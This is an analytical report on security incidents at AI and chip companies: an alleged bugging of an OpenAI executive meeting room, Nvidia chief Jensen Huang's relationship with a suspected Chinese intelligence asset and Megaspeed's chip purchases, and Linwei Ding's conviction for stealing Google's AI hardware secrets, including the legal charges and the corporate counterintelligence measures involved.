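OpenAI determined that someone had installed the device on or about 28 September. The company's cameras showed Alfozan near the room between 2:18 and 6:30 that afternoon, and on ten days that month. He had no authority to attend meetings there, and only executives and their assistants could reserve the room. The room had no camera inside, so no footage shows anyone installing the recorder.

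Staff found the recorder on 30 September, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of the television. It was a thumb-sized circuit board with a microphone and a memory card, made by the Shenzhen company Seeed. Hobbyists worldwide buy such boards for around $15, so its Chinese origin doesn't indicate who was behind the recording. OpenAI called the device sophisticated and designed to evade detection, according to *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room planned to fly* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. If so, the sophistication was in the software, since anyone can buy the hardware.

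By 5 October there was a camera in the room, and at 1:20 that afternoon it recorded Alfozan checking behind the television. A photo caption in KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* says the footage shows him planting the recorder. But staff had found the recorder described in the complaint five days earlier, so the footage can't show him planting that one.

The same day, according to the affidavit, Alfozan left a bag in a printer room. Security staff searched it and found his wallet, his identity card and a second Seeed board, which they kept. He collected the bag the next day and sent the company a list of things he said someone had stolen, including a credit card, about $500 in cash and a pair of sunglasses. The list did not include a circuit board. Prosecutors may argue that he left it out on purpose, though a $15 board would also be easy to forget when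 reporting $500 missing.

### The audio files and the Saudi contacts

OpenAI copied the recorder's memory card but could not recover or decrypt any of its files, so in mid-October there was no public evidence that the device had captured a conversation. OpenAI and the Justice Department described the contents as encrypted, but Gioino notes that the affidavit says only that they "may have been" encrypted.

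Prosecutors have since said they found hundreds of audio files on Alfozan's personal computer. Dozens were recorded at OpenAI throughout September, and many of those contain discussions of "what may be trade secrets", according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026), which summarizes CNBC's reporting. If the recorder was placed behind the television on about 28 September, most of that month's recordings must have come from another device or an earlier installation.

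*Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026), from the small local outlet Focal News, gives further details from a later prosecution filing. Prosecutors say that at least one recording includes representatives of a foreign government, and that they found AI-generated transcripts that Alfozan had sorted by date and content. The sorting would suggest that he meant to use the transcripts, but would not show for what purpose.

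Prosecutors had not explained the purpose of the recordings when they asked the court in October to keep him in jail. An employee might secretly record executives to sell what they say, impress a future employer, expose wrongdoing or find out whether his own job is safe. Only some of these motives would involve a foreign state.

The evidence of Saudi contacts is mostly messages about work. Prosecutors allege that Alfozan was often in touch on WhatsApp in 2025 and 2026 with an unnamed member of the Saudi royal family who was recruiting him for a planned AI initiative in Saudi Arabia. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Accused of Bugging Executive Conference Room Ordered Held Pending Trial* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the royal wrote that "Saudi needs you more" than the US, and Alfozan allegedly replied "100", meaning he agreed. Prosecutors also say he told the royal he would not leave OpenAI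 until his shares had vested.

A foreign intelligence service could use a job offer to approach an engineer, but a government recruiting a Saudi engineer for its own AI programme would send similar messages. Alfozan was also a venture partner at a Saudi investment firm, which gave him another ordinary reason to have contacts in Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors have not publicly described any message in which a Saudi official asked him to record anyone.

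The travel plans are also ambiguous. Alfozan had booked one-way tickets to Saudi Arabia for himself, his wife and their baby son for 12 October, three days after the arrest. His lawyers say he bought them more than two weeks before the alleged installation and planned to spend about two months' paternity leave there before returning to the Bay Area. If so, he didn't buy the tickets in a panic when the recorder disappeared. But the alleged questions about meeting rooms probably came even earlier, so he could still have planned to record first and then leave.

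His wife and son left the day after his arrest. Prosecutors say a Saudi military official booked and paid for their business-class tickets, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*. This suggests someone in the Saudi government was willing to help the family quickly. It is weaker evidence about the recordings, because a government may help an arrested citizen's relatives whatever he has done.

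### The rulings on bail

At a hearing on 19 October, prosecutors argued that Alfozan would flee. Saudi Arabia has no extradition treaty with the United States, and he had at least two bank accounts there. His lawyers proposed that he stay at home with a GPS monitor and surrender his passport. They said he had lived in the US for 15 years, had studied at MIT and Berkeley, and had an interview for US citizenship in November.

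Magistrate Judge Alex Tse ordered Alfozan held without bail, finding a "significant" risk that he would not appear in court, according to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026). Tse was troubled by a letter from the Saudi consulate in Los Angeles offering to cover the entire bond. The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case* reports that he asked whether the consulate would cover even a $10 million bond and compared the offer to a blank check. A bond is meant to keep a defendant from fleeing because he would lose the money, but Alfozan would lose nothing if a foreign government paid.

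In mid-November his lawyer, David Rizk, asked the court to reconsider. Rizk's motion said prosecutors had admitted finding "no new evidence" that Alfozan was stealing trade secrets or acting as an unregistered Saudi agent. Prosecutors replied that the motion wrongly assumed their investigation was complete and dismissed the seriousness of the charge Alfozan does face.

On 24 November Judge Tse granted release on a $1 million bond. "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," he said, adding that the government did not have one. He was speaking about the evidence at a bail hearing, so his remark does not clear Alfozan of spying and has little bearing on the interception charge. Alfozan had to wear an ankle monitor and stay in Northern California. He was to pay $500,000 himself, and three long-standing friends were to guarantee the rest, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge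 Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026). This partly addressed the judge's worry in October, since Alfozan and his friends would lose their own money if he fled.

The next day, prosecutors moved to revoke his release, arguing that he had as much reason to flee as before. His lawyer said he was complying with every condition. A district judge deciding such a motion does not have to defer to the magistrate. The court set a hearing for 3 December, but it is unclear how the judge ruled. Jury selection is due to begin on 20 January 2027.

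### What the interception charge requires

The charge falls under the federal Wiretap Act, which also covers hidden microphones despite its name. Prosecutors must prove that Alfozan intentionally used, or tried to use, a device to intercept an oral communication. The Act defines an oral communication as speech by people who reasonably expect that nobody is intercepting it. Executives in a closed meeting room would normally meet that test.

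Federal law usually lets someone taking part in a conversation record it without telling the others, unless he does so to commit a crime or another legal wrong. California generally requires everyone's consent, but prosecutors brought a federal charge, so it matters whether Alfozan was in the room. In the November filing, prosecutors wrote that he had recorded many meetings that he "had no authority to, and did not, attend".

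The Act also requires a link to interstate or foreign commerce. Using a device on the premises of a business whose operations affect such commerce is enough, so prosecutors should have little trouble meeting this requirement for a device used at OpenAI.

| What prosecutors must prove | Reported evidence | Possible gap |
|---|---|---|
| Alfozan used a recorder or tried to | Footage of him behind the television, a second board in his bag, audio files on his computer | No footage of the installation |
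| He acted intentionally | Questions about meeting rooms, chatbot prompts | Someone else may have typed the prompts |
| The speech was private | A room reserved for executives and their guests | Some recordings may come from more open places |
| No participant agreed | Prosecutors say nobody at OpenAI authorised the recording | He may have taken part in some conversations |

Because an attempt is enough, the case can still succeed even though the memory card is unreadable. Prosecutors do not need to show that anyone said anything valuable, that Alfozan passed it on, or why he wanted it. The audio files would strengthen the case considerably if the jury accepts that he made them, but he was charged before prosecutors made them public.

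Espionage would be much harder to prove. To convict Alfozan as an unregistered foreign agent, prosecutors would have to show that he agreed to act under the direction or control of a foreign government or official, and a job offer from a royal does not show this. Economic espionage requires proof of a trade secret and of intent to benefit a foreign state. Some of the evidence might be in Saudi Arabia or in classified intercepts, which agencies are reluctant to reveal. OpenAI might also have to explain in court which of its executives' remarks were trade secrets.

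The officials who announced the arrest described it in broader terms than the charge. Craig Missakian, the US attorney in San Francisco, said it showed his office's efforts to prosecute people who "seek to steal our technology". FBI director Kash Patel said protecting such technology was one of the bureau's highest counterintelligence priorities. Their statements show what they suspected, but the interception charge, which carries up to five years in prison, does not require a jury to decide whether Alfozan stole technology or spied. Prosecutors can still ask a grand jury for further charges if they find more evidence.

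### What OpenAI noticed, and when

OpenAI found the recorder about two days after it was apparently installed, which is quick for a hidden device. The recordings on Alfozan's computer are the prosecution's stronger evidence against him. But if they do come from throughout September, the company missed several weeks of earlier eavesdropping, and its security was worse than the two-day figure suggests.

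The Justice Department says only that "OpenAI personnel" found the device. The discovery would reflect well on the security department if its team made it during a planned search, but it would have been luck if an employee happened to look behind the television while fixing a cable. Planned searches often use a radio receiver, which can find a microphone that transmits but not one that only saves sound to a memory card. Finding a device that doesn't transmit usually requires looking behind furniture or using equipment that detects hidden electronics.

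The engineer's alleged questions to OpenAI's internal agent gave the company an earlier chance to notice something. Gioino asked OpenAI whether the questions had raised an alert before the discovery, but it had not replied by publication. Employees presumably ask such an agent about meeting rooms all the time, so an alert for every question would overwhelm investigators. The questions would look more suspicious alongside camera footage of the same engineer repeatedly near a room he had no reason to visit. But someone would have had to connect the questions with the footage, and most companies do not review office footage until something has gone wrong.

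OpenAI's response after the discovery seems to have been more effective. It copied the memory card, worked with the FBI and did not announce the find. A camera was then in place when Alfozan allegedly came back to check the television. Without that footage, investigators would have had only a recorder with unreadable files and an engineer who was often nearby. The company also involved the authorities within days, which it had not done after the forum break-in of 2023.

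The search of the bag could cause problems at trial. Constitutional limits on searches apply to the government and to people acting on its behalf, but not to a company acting for itself. OpenAI was working with the FBI by 5 October, so the defence could ask whether the security staff searched the bag on their own initiative. Their reason for opening it may also matter, since staff often look inside a lost bag to find its owner.

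### The people in OpenAI's security department

Aristedes Mahairas, who heads corporate security at OpenAI, previously ran the special operations and cyber division of the FBI's New York office. Corporate security usually protects buildings and staff and conducts internal investigations, while a separate team defends a company's computers. The alleged bugging involved both kinds of security because the recorder was in a room and some of the evidence was in chatbot and computer records.

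The names, number and duties of the people OpenAI has reportedly hired from the CIA are not public. An FBI agent learns to collect evidence that will hold up in court, which is what OpenAI needed after it found the recorder. A CIA operations officer, who recruits and runs human sources abroad, learns how to persuade people to hand over secrets and can recognise when someone is doing the same to a colleague. If Alfozan had told the company about the messages, a former operations officer might have asked earlier why a foreign royal was courting an engineer, but employees have little reason to tell their employer that they are discussing another job.

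OpenAI advertised a job for a senior global security investigator that combines some of these skills, with base pay of up to $500,000. In a case like Alfozan's, the investigator might compare door records with camera times, look up what the suspect had asked internal software, and prepare the results for the FBI.

The security clearance that this post requires would help if the government had a classified warning about a particular employee. The FBI could then tell the investigator more than it could tell an uncleared colleague, if it saw a need to. But a clearance does not give its holder a right to see government files. It normally lapses some time after the holder leaves a job that requires it, so the requirement favours people who have left government recently or who work for another contractor. A clearance would also be useful for selling to the military.

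### Turnstiles, "tented spaces" and Meta's closed building

Press reports describe OpenAI's offices as divided by turnstiles and "tented spaces". A tent is a group of people allowed to know about a project. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had adopted "information tenting" to limit who could learn about sensitive algorithms and new products. While OpenAI was developing its o1 model, staff had to check that a colleague was on the project before discussing it in a shared area. The company had also begun using fingerprint scans at some doors.

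The turnstiles keep people out of areas where they don't work and record who went in and when. An employee can get through by following a colleague or borrowing a badge, but an investigator can later compare the entries with camera footage, so the records can be more useful than the barrier. The tents limit how much one person can give away. An engineer who knows only how a model's training data was filtered cannot tell a foreign service how the rest of the model was built, even under pressure.

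A hidden recorder gets around much of this because executives from several projects meet in the same room, where one microphone may pick up information that OpenAI carefully keeps apart elsewhere. The room also hosted briefings with government officials and business partners. Alfozan had no authority to use it, but the October footage shows him inside. Perhaps the door was usually unlocked and the restriction applied only to bookings, which would be easy to fix, or perhaps OpenAI and the FBI left it open after installing their camera.

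Meta has gone further by housing its Superintelligence Lab in a closed building. Restricting access to a building is simpler to enforce than tents, since a guard only has to know who is allowed in. It would probably prevent an engineer in another department from leaving a recorder there, but not a member of the lab. OpenAI's tents could in principle keep one team's work secret from another team, but they depend on hundreds of people remembering who is allowed to know what.

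Both arrangements make research slower. A researcher who cannot ask the next team whether it has already tried an idea may spend weeks repeating a failed experiment. The slowdown is probably worse at OpenAI, where most employees work on AI, than at Meta, where most work on advertising, social networks and other products and rarely need to enter the lab.

Neither company has gone as far as the US government does in rooms for classified discussions. Visitors to those rooms usually leave phones and other personal electronics outside, and guards may inspect what they carry in. Such rules would make it much harder to bring in a hidden recorder, but few technology companies could work that way all day. Applying them only in one or two executive meeting rooms would be easier and would cover the conversations a spy would most like to hear.

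### Paul Nakasone's seat on the board

OpenAI's best-known recruit from the intelligence world is Paul Nakasone, a retired general who in June 2024 joined its board, which sits above the security department. He had led the NSA and US Cyber Command, the military's computer-warfare organisation, from 2018 until early 2024. He also joined the board's safety and security committee, which advises on important decisions in both areas.

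Edward Snowden, the former NSA contractor who revealed the agency's mass surveillance programmes in 2013, called Nakasone's appointment a betrayal of people's rights and told them never to trust OpenAI. Users tell ChatGPT about their health, relationships and political views, which could reveal a great deal to an intelligence agency. Critics fear that a former NSA director would make the company more willing to share those conversations. They could also cite his record. In a December 2023 letter to Senator Ron Wyden, Nakasone confirmed that the NSA bought some commercially available records of Americans' internet traffic, which it could buy without a warrant.

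A related worry is the revolving door, in which officials leave government for companies that sell to it or that it regulates. Former officials know whom to call, and serving officials may favor a company they hope to work for. A year after Nakasone's appointment, OpenAI won a Defense Department contract worth up to $200 million. There is no evidence that he helped, and a few weeks later the department gave contracts with the same maximum value to Anthropic, Google and xAI, which suggests that OpenAI did not need a former NSA director on its board to win one.

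OpenAI replied that it needed his knowledge of cybersecurity to protect its systems from increasingly capable attackers. This is a reasonable argument, since few people know as much about how states break into networks. A director also does not normally handle user data or decide how to answer a particular request for it. The government can demand users' conversations through the courts regardless of who sits on the board, so the NSA would gain little direct access from having an ally there.

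The objection is stronger when applied to how the company responds to such demands. A company can hand over everything an agency asks for, or challenge a broad request in court and insist on a narrower one. Directors influence this through the executives and policies they approve, and a director who spent years making such requests may find them more reasonable than most users would. OpenAI publishes counts of government requests for user data, but US law lets companies report national security requests only in broad ranges. An outsider would struggle to tell whether the company has become more cooperative since Nakasone joined.

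## Nvidia's chief executive and a suspected Chinese agent

In November 2026, Nvidia's directors had to decide whether their chief executive was a security risk. Jensen Huang, who co-founded Nvidia and had led it for 33 years, admitted to an affair with Alice Huang, an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company. They are not related. US officials suspect her of working for Chinese intelligence and are investigating whether Megaspeed sent Nvidia chips to China. Jensen Huang resigned on 12 November, but the board reinstated him 11 days later. As of 6 December, he was Nvidia's president, chief executive and a director.

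### From the first inquiry to the Senate hearing

Alice Huang became Megaspeed's managing director in 2023, according to CBS News' *Timeline of a scandal*. In 2024 the Commerce Department, which enforces US export controls, noticed suspicious activity and began investigating the company. In May 2025 its investigators asked Nvidia for records of sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. That month US agents and Singaporean officials inspected Megaspeed and interviewed Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) gave these dates in a joint statement on 16 November, saying they wanted to correct inaccurate reports.

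On 5 November 2026, three House committee chairmen described Alice Huang as a "publicly reported" Chinese intelligence asset, according to IANS. Within days the affair was public and Jensen Huang had admitted it. *Jensen Huang resigns from Nvidia after affair scandal* (Orton, 2026) reports that he gave up all three of his positions on 12 November. The finance chief, Colette Kress, became interim chief executive.

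Nvidia's chair said the board "does not intend" to bring Huang back (Nolan, 2026, *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang*). Days later, on Sunday 22 November, President Trump publicly urged Nvidia to reinstate him, and the directors voted unanimously to do so the next day. Trump said the government had no evidence of unlawful conduct by Huang (Orton, 2026, *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*).

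House members questioned Huang behind closed doors for more than 11 hours on 1 December. Two days later he testified in public before the Senate Banking Committee. He disclosed that Trump had called him twice during his absence and that Vice President JD Vance had offered to have officials reassure the board about his return, according to *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026).

### The allegations against Alice Huang

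The most serious allegations come from unnamed US officials. They believe that the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service, recruited Alice Huang, and that surveillance showed her feeding information to Beijing, according to reports that Ma summarises. The surveillance could be strong evidence, but the officials have not released it, so outsiders cannot judge what, if anything, she passed on or to whom. China's foreign ministry calls the allegation "purely unsubstantiated". As of 1 December there were no public charges or court filings in the Megaspeed case, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026).

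Huang told House committee leaders in writing that he did not believe she was a spy. He may well be sincere, but a competent spy would have given him no reason to suspect her.

CIA director John Ratcliffe spoke about the case on 5 December at a defence forum in California. He said any Chinese national is "required to share information with Chinese intelligence services and the Chinese government". Republic World's *CIA Chief Flags China's Intelligence Links In Nvidia Chip Controversy* (2026) reports that he also said Huang should have disclosed the relationship. Political Wire's *CIA Director Confirms Alice Huang's Chinese Spy Ties* (2026) quotes a New York Times report that Ratcliffe had "broadly confirmed" Alice Huang's ties to Chinese intelligence.

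Clarke (2026) argues in *No, New York Times* that Ratcliffe did not confirm this, because his remark was about every Chinese national and not about one in particular. Clarke, who has given expert testimony on Chinese law, thinks Ratcliffe had the National Intelligence Law in mind. That law requires citizens to assist intelligence work but sets no specific penalty for refusing, although anyone who obstructs intelligence officers can be detained for up to 15 days. Clarke adds that the lack of a specific penalty makes little practical difference, since the Chinese state can threaten people without a legal basis. The law therefore makes it plausible that Alice Huang would have cooperated if asked, but it does not show that anyone asked her.

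Geraghty (2026), in *Enough With the Implausible 'Alice Huang Might Not Be a Spy' Spin*, argues by contrast that Ratcliffe would not have briefed the Gang of Eight, the senior members of Congress who receive the most sensitive intelligence, unless there was a significant threat. The briefing suggests that the CIA took the case seriously. But if it took place after the affair became front-page news, the members would have wanted a briefing even if the evidence was weak.

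Geraghty also argues that Alice Huang's formal status is irrelevant, because anyone who reports back to the Chinese government is in effect a spy. That is a sensible way to think about the harm, but whether she reported back is the point in dispute. Judging by Ratcliffe's public statements, Clarke has the better argument.

### Whether any secret was lost

Nobody has publicly identified an Nvidia secret that reached China through Alice Huang. Tuddenham reports that when the affair came out, the board said it saw no sign of harm to the company's secrets or to national security. But that assessment was preliminary and may change, because a committee of independent directors was still investigating when the board reinstated Huang, and Nvidia said the inquiry would continue to its conclusion.

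Huang told Congress that he gave her no sensitive information about Nvidia or its chips, but he admitted leaving her alone with his phone and laptop, according to Davis (2026), in *Trump spy chief's truth bomb reveals 'de facto' scandal*. His denial does not rule out that she read something on those devices while he was out of the room.

The risk depends on whether the devices were locked, how long she had them and what was on them. Someone who had seen Huang type his passcode could have photographed his messages in a few minutes and left almost no trace. Copying files or installing spyware would probably have left more evidence. Investigators could compare Huang's known movements with the times when someone unlocked the devices, though older records may be gone.

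A chief executive's phone might well hold messages about unannounced products, what officials have said about export rules, and which customers will get scarce chips, though it is unlikely to hold the full design of a processor. Huang could also have mentioned such things in conversation without thinking of them as secrets. A forensic examination that found nothing would not rule this out.

Public statements about whether Huang is under investigation are hard to reconcile. Trump said on 9 November that the FBI was "looking into" a related matter involving Huang, but Attorney General Todd Blanche has said the Justice Department is not currently investigating him.

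### Megaspeed's chips and the export controls

Megaspeed bought Nvidia hardware for its data centres, and press reports in 2025 valued the purchases at billions of dollars. Commerce asked Nvidia about direct and indirect sales, because many Nvidia chips reach data centres inside servers that other companies build. Super Micro, a server maker run by a friend of Huang's, says Megaspeed was never its customer, Fortune reported on 13 November.

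The controls date from October 2022, when the Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced computing chips and the computers that contain them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised them. Broadly, an exporter needs a licence to send such chips to China or to sell them to a Chinese-owned company elsewhere. A Singapore company without a Chinese parent could usually buy them freely, which makes it useful to a Chinese buyer who cannot. It would be an offence to send the chips on to China without a licence, or to hide who they were really for.

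Huang maintains that Nvidia did not knowingly sell to companies that diverted chips to China, according to CBS News' *Read Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's opening statement to the Senate Banking Committee*. But under US export rules, a company that ignored clear warning signs can be treated as having known. It therefore matters when Nvidia first had doubts about Megaspeed.

Huang testified that he learned of the government's investigation in 2024, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Nvidia later found out that Megaspeed did not want it to look into some of the chips in its data centres. Nvidia did not put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list until June 2025, at least five months after Huang learned of the investigation. Any sales during those months would be the hardest for Nvidia to defend.

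Huang, who had long denied that smugglers were taking Nvidia's chips into China, also told the senators that he now believed it was happening. He did not blame Megaspeed, which denies wrongdoing.

Chinese developers may not need to smuggle chips. In *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, cites reports that they remotely use advanced American chips located in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. An inspector could not detect this use by counting the chips in a data centre, because none would be missing.

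Hours after Nvidia reinstated Huang, the Commerce Department moved to put Megaspeed on its Entity List, as ChinaTechNews.com reported in *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026). American suppliers now need a licence to sell Megaspeed anything covered by the export rules, and officials will normally refuse one. The department cited a "significant risk" that Megaspeed and six other companies were or would become involved in diverting chips, but did not say that any had been diverted, as Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out. Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed 17 months earlier, so the listing probably matters more to other suppliers.

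The listing may also be fairly easy to get around. A rule that would automatically extend such restrictions to certain affiliates of listed companies is on hold until 10 January 2027, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). In the meantime, a new affiliate could buy chips until officials noticed it and added it to the list.

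Democrats in Congress are examining whether Nvidia influenced the original investigation, according to Outlook India's *Did Nvidia's Intervention Affect A US Investigation Into Suspected China Chip Diversion?* (2026). Unnamed officials told the New York Times that Nvidia's general counsel contacted the investigators in August 2025 and said a senior Commerce Department official had given permission. Companies have legitimate reasons to speak to investigators, so the contact alone is weak evidence of interference. The department says it acted "strictly by the book".

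### The alleged campaign to obtain AI chips

Chen Yixin, head of the Ministry of State Security, allegedly leads a working group there that tries to acquire advanced AI chips, according to Deccan Chronicle's *China's Spy Agency Made Advanced AI Chips Priority* (2026). The group reportedly helps Chinese companies buy and smuggle chips, and gathers intelligence on chipmakers and their suppliers. The public evidence is thin, because Deccan Chronicle took the story from the Indian news agency PTI, which was relaying another report. Chen has repeatedly called resisting Western technology restrictions an important responsibility of his agency, which is consistent with the allegation but doesn't prove it.

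Obtaining chips and stealing chip designs are different activities, and reports on the Huang affair often run them together.

| | Obtaining chips | Stealing designs |
|---|---|---|
| What China would gain | More computing power, soon | Help in making its own chips, later |
| Main obstacles | Export controls and checks on customers | Guarded servers, then a shortage of advanced factories |
| Most useful helper | A buyer or shipper outside China | An engineer with access to the files |
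| Likely US charge | Breaking export controls | Theft of trade secrets or economic espionage |
| Public evidence in this case | An investigation of Megaspeed, without public charges | Suspicion of Alice Huang, without an identified secret |

Owning a chip does not reveal much about how to design one. Engineers can take a processor apart and photograph its layers, but working out the design from the photographs is slow, and Nvidia may have released a better model before they finish.

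Spying on Nvidia could help people smuggle its chips. A source close to the company's leadership might learn which distributors had stock, how the company checked its customers or when it planned to visit a data centre. There is no public evidence that Alice Huang obtained such information from Jensen Huang. If she did, it could have been valuable to China even without any details of chip design.

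### How a source is cultivated

Eric O'Neill, the former FBI counterintelligence operative, says an approach can start with an ordinary business introduction. An intelligence officer typically looks for someone with access, learns what that person enjoys or lacks, and builds a friendship before asking for anything valuable. The early requests are small and harmless, so that the target gets used to answering.

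Suppose a data-centre executive meets the boss of a chip company at a conference. She asks which events he will attend next. A month later she asks whether chip supplies will be tight in the spring, because she has a data centre to fill. Later she asks what a minister thinks of the export rules, and then whether the boss could introduce them. A chip buyer has a business reason to ask each of these questions, so the boss would struggle to say which one went too far.

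An intelligence service that uses a romance to gather information may never need to reveal itself. It doesn't offer the target money, which he could refuse or report, and he may pass on useful information for years while believing he is talking to his partner about work.

If the unnamed officials are right that the ministry recruited Alice Huang, someone must have cultivated or pressured her too. Recruiting a person who already knows the target is often easier than training an officer and arranging a meeting. She might have had little choice, given Clarke's account of how China can compel its citizens. She could have cared about Jensen Huang and still answered the ministry's questions about him, so investigators would learn very little from whether the relationship was sincere.

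O'Neill says the warning signs are harder to recognise in someone the executive trusts. By the time a security professional speaks up, he told Fortune, the executive "may already be emotionally invested and unwilling to listen". So a warning is most likely to work in the first weeks, when the evidence is weakest and the new partner is most likely to be innocent.

### Who can overrule a chief executive

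Nvidia made its 16 counterintelligence hires in 2026, a year after the sales to Megaspeed had ended, so they came too late to stop them. If the new hires knew of the relationship, they might have warned Huang about it, but they could not have ordered him to end it, hand over his phone or stay away from the White House. A head of security who investigates the chief executive is usually investigating the person who controls his budget and can fire him.

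Nvidia's board is the only body inside the company that can overrule its chief executive. Senator Pete Ricketts and others want to subpoena the directors, partly to find out what they knew about the affair and when. If security staff had concerns but no way to tell the directors, hiring more security staff would not have helped.

Without dismissing anyone, a board can require executives to disclose close relationships with customers and suppliers, keep work off personal devices, and stay out of decisions that affect a partner's company. It can also let the head of security speak to independent directors without asking the chief executive. Government employees with security clearances generally have to report close contacts with foreigners, but a private executive's duty to do so depends largely on company rules. The merit of Ratcliffe's complaint that Huang failed to disclose the relationship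 therefore depends partly on what Nvidia required of him.

Nvidia has since formed a committee of independent directors to oversee export compliance and national security risks. It is also looking for a chief compliance officer, who will report to a board committee and could therefore give directors bad news about chip sales without going through Huang. Nvidia did not announce a similar reporting line for its counterintelligence staff, although the new committee could create one.

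Such powers matter only if directors are willing to use them. Nvidia's board said it was satisfied with Huang's candour, and that input from senior levels of the US government had made it confident he posed no national security risk. Asking the government was sensible, since its agencies know far more about Alice Huang than any director does. But the president had just publicly called for Huang's return, which makes the administration's assurances weaker evidence. The board also had to consider how losing the founder would affect the company, which makes it hard to enforce strict conditions against him.

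Training can reduce the risk. Michael Evanoff, the security chief at Verkada, told Tuddenham that executives should have a counterintelligence briefing before travelling abroad. In countries known for corporate espionage, he recommends borrowed phones and laptops that hold no company information. Someone left alone with a borrowed laptop would find little on it unless the user had logged in to email. A simpler rule against leaving work devices with anyone would also protect executives at home.

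At the hearing, Senator Katie Britt suggested that Huang's mistakes came from arrogance rather than naivety. A good course might have been enough if he did not know how intelligence services work, but it would do little for an executive who understood the danger and assumed it did not apply to him.

For this reason O'Neill also wants companies to give others a way to intervene when the boss will not listen. An executive could agree in advance that the head of security may take concerns about him to a named director, who can restrict his dealings with a particular customer while someone investigates. He is more likely to accept this before he has met anyone it might affect. The arrangement would intrude on his private life, and a colleague with a grudge could misuse it. The director should therefore require specific evidence, such as an undisclosed relationship with a customer under investigation,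 and not act on a partner's nationality alone.

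## A theft conviction at Google and approaches to employees

Linwei Ding's theft of trade secrets from Google is probably the best-documented theft of AI secrets so far. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Ding, an engineer, of stealing the secrets and of economic espionage for China. In August the judge threw out all the espionage convictions because prosecutors had not proved that Ding meant to help the Chinese government. The theft convictions stand, though he is appealing.

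Some later reports leave out the August ruling, which overturned the espionage convictions. In December, IANS summarised the New York Times and mentioned only the January verdict, which an FBI official had called the first of its kind.

### Ding's job and the copying

Google hired Ding, a Chinese national, in 2019. He worked on software that helped graphics processors, the chips most companies use to train AI models, run efficiently in Google's data centres. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), the job gave him permission to read confidential documents about the hardware, the software and the models that ran on them.

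Prosecutors alleged that he copied material from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023. He pasted it from Google's files into Apple Notes on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs, and uploaded them to a personal Google Cloud account. Google's software logged certain transfers out of its network. But a PDF made from a note is a new file, without the original's name or digital fingerprint, which is probably why the method worked for so long.

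The stolen trade secrets fell into seven categories. They covered the design of Google's own AI chips, the machines that hold them, the software that makes thousands of chips work together, and a custom network card, but not model weights.

Reports differ on how much he copied. After the verdict, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* put it at more than 2,000 pages. Courthouse News' *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese companies* gives the government's count as 1,255 documents and about 14,000 pages. The larger figure probably covers everything he copied, and the smaller one only the trade secrets. Prosecutors said 105 of the documents contained trade secrets, which would come to 2,100 pages if they averaged 20 pages each.

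### His two Chinese companies

In June 2022, less than a month after the first upload, Ding received emails from the chief executive of Rongshu, a young Beijing technology company. The emails indicated that the company had offered him the job of chief technology officer, at about $14,800 a month plus a bonus and shares. Ding was in China from late October 2022 to late March 2023, and joined meetings there to raise money for Rongshu.

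By the end of May 2023 Ding had founded a company of his own, Shanghai Zhisuan, to make software for managing large groups of AI chips. MiraclePlus, a Chinese programme that invests in startups, accepted Zhisuan, and an affiliate took 7% of the company in exchange for funding. He did not tell Google about either business. In November 2023 he sent colleagues a document that mentioned their experience with Google's computing platform and added, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

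### How Google found out

On 2 December 2023 Ding uploaded more files from China to a second personal account, and this time Google noticed. Six days later he told a Google investigator that he had wanted a record of his own work and had no intention of leaving. He signed a statement that he had deleted all the company information in his possession, but did not mention the more than 1,000 files he had uploaded earlier.

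He booked a one-way ticket to Beijing on 14 December and resigned on 26 December. On 29 December Google learned that he had presented Zhisuan to investors in Beijing as its chief executive. According to the Justice Department's indictment, Google then cut off his access, searched his network history and found the earlier uploads, which had begun 19 months before.

Google's logs already contained the evidence when the investigator spoke to Ding on 8 December, and searching them that day would probably have exposed him. The delay mattered because, according to the Justice Department, he downloaded the stolen files to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned, and therefore after he signed the statement.

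Google's investigators also checked the cameras at Ding's building and saw another employee scanning his badge on 4, 6 and 8 December, while Ding was in China. The employee was one of his former interns, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). Google had an automatic alert for accounts that logged in from one place while the owner's badge opened a door in another. If Ding logged in from China on those days, the scans should have set off the alert, but it is unclear whether they did.

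The FBI searched his home on 6 January 2024, the day before his flight.

### Trade secret theft and economic espionage

Prosecutors charged Ding with seven counts of each offence, one for each category of secrets. The two offences are similar, but prosecutors must prove a different intent for each.

| | Theft of trade secrets | Economic espionage |
|---|---|---|
| Information | A trade secret related to a product or service in interstate or foreign commerce | Any trade secret |
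| Act | Knowingly stealing, copying or receiving it without permission | The same |
| Intended benefit | Economic benefit to anyone except the owner | Any benefit to a foreign government, a body it controls or its agent; knowing of the benefit is enough |
| Harm to the owner | The defendant must intend it or know of it | Not required |
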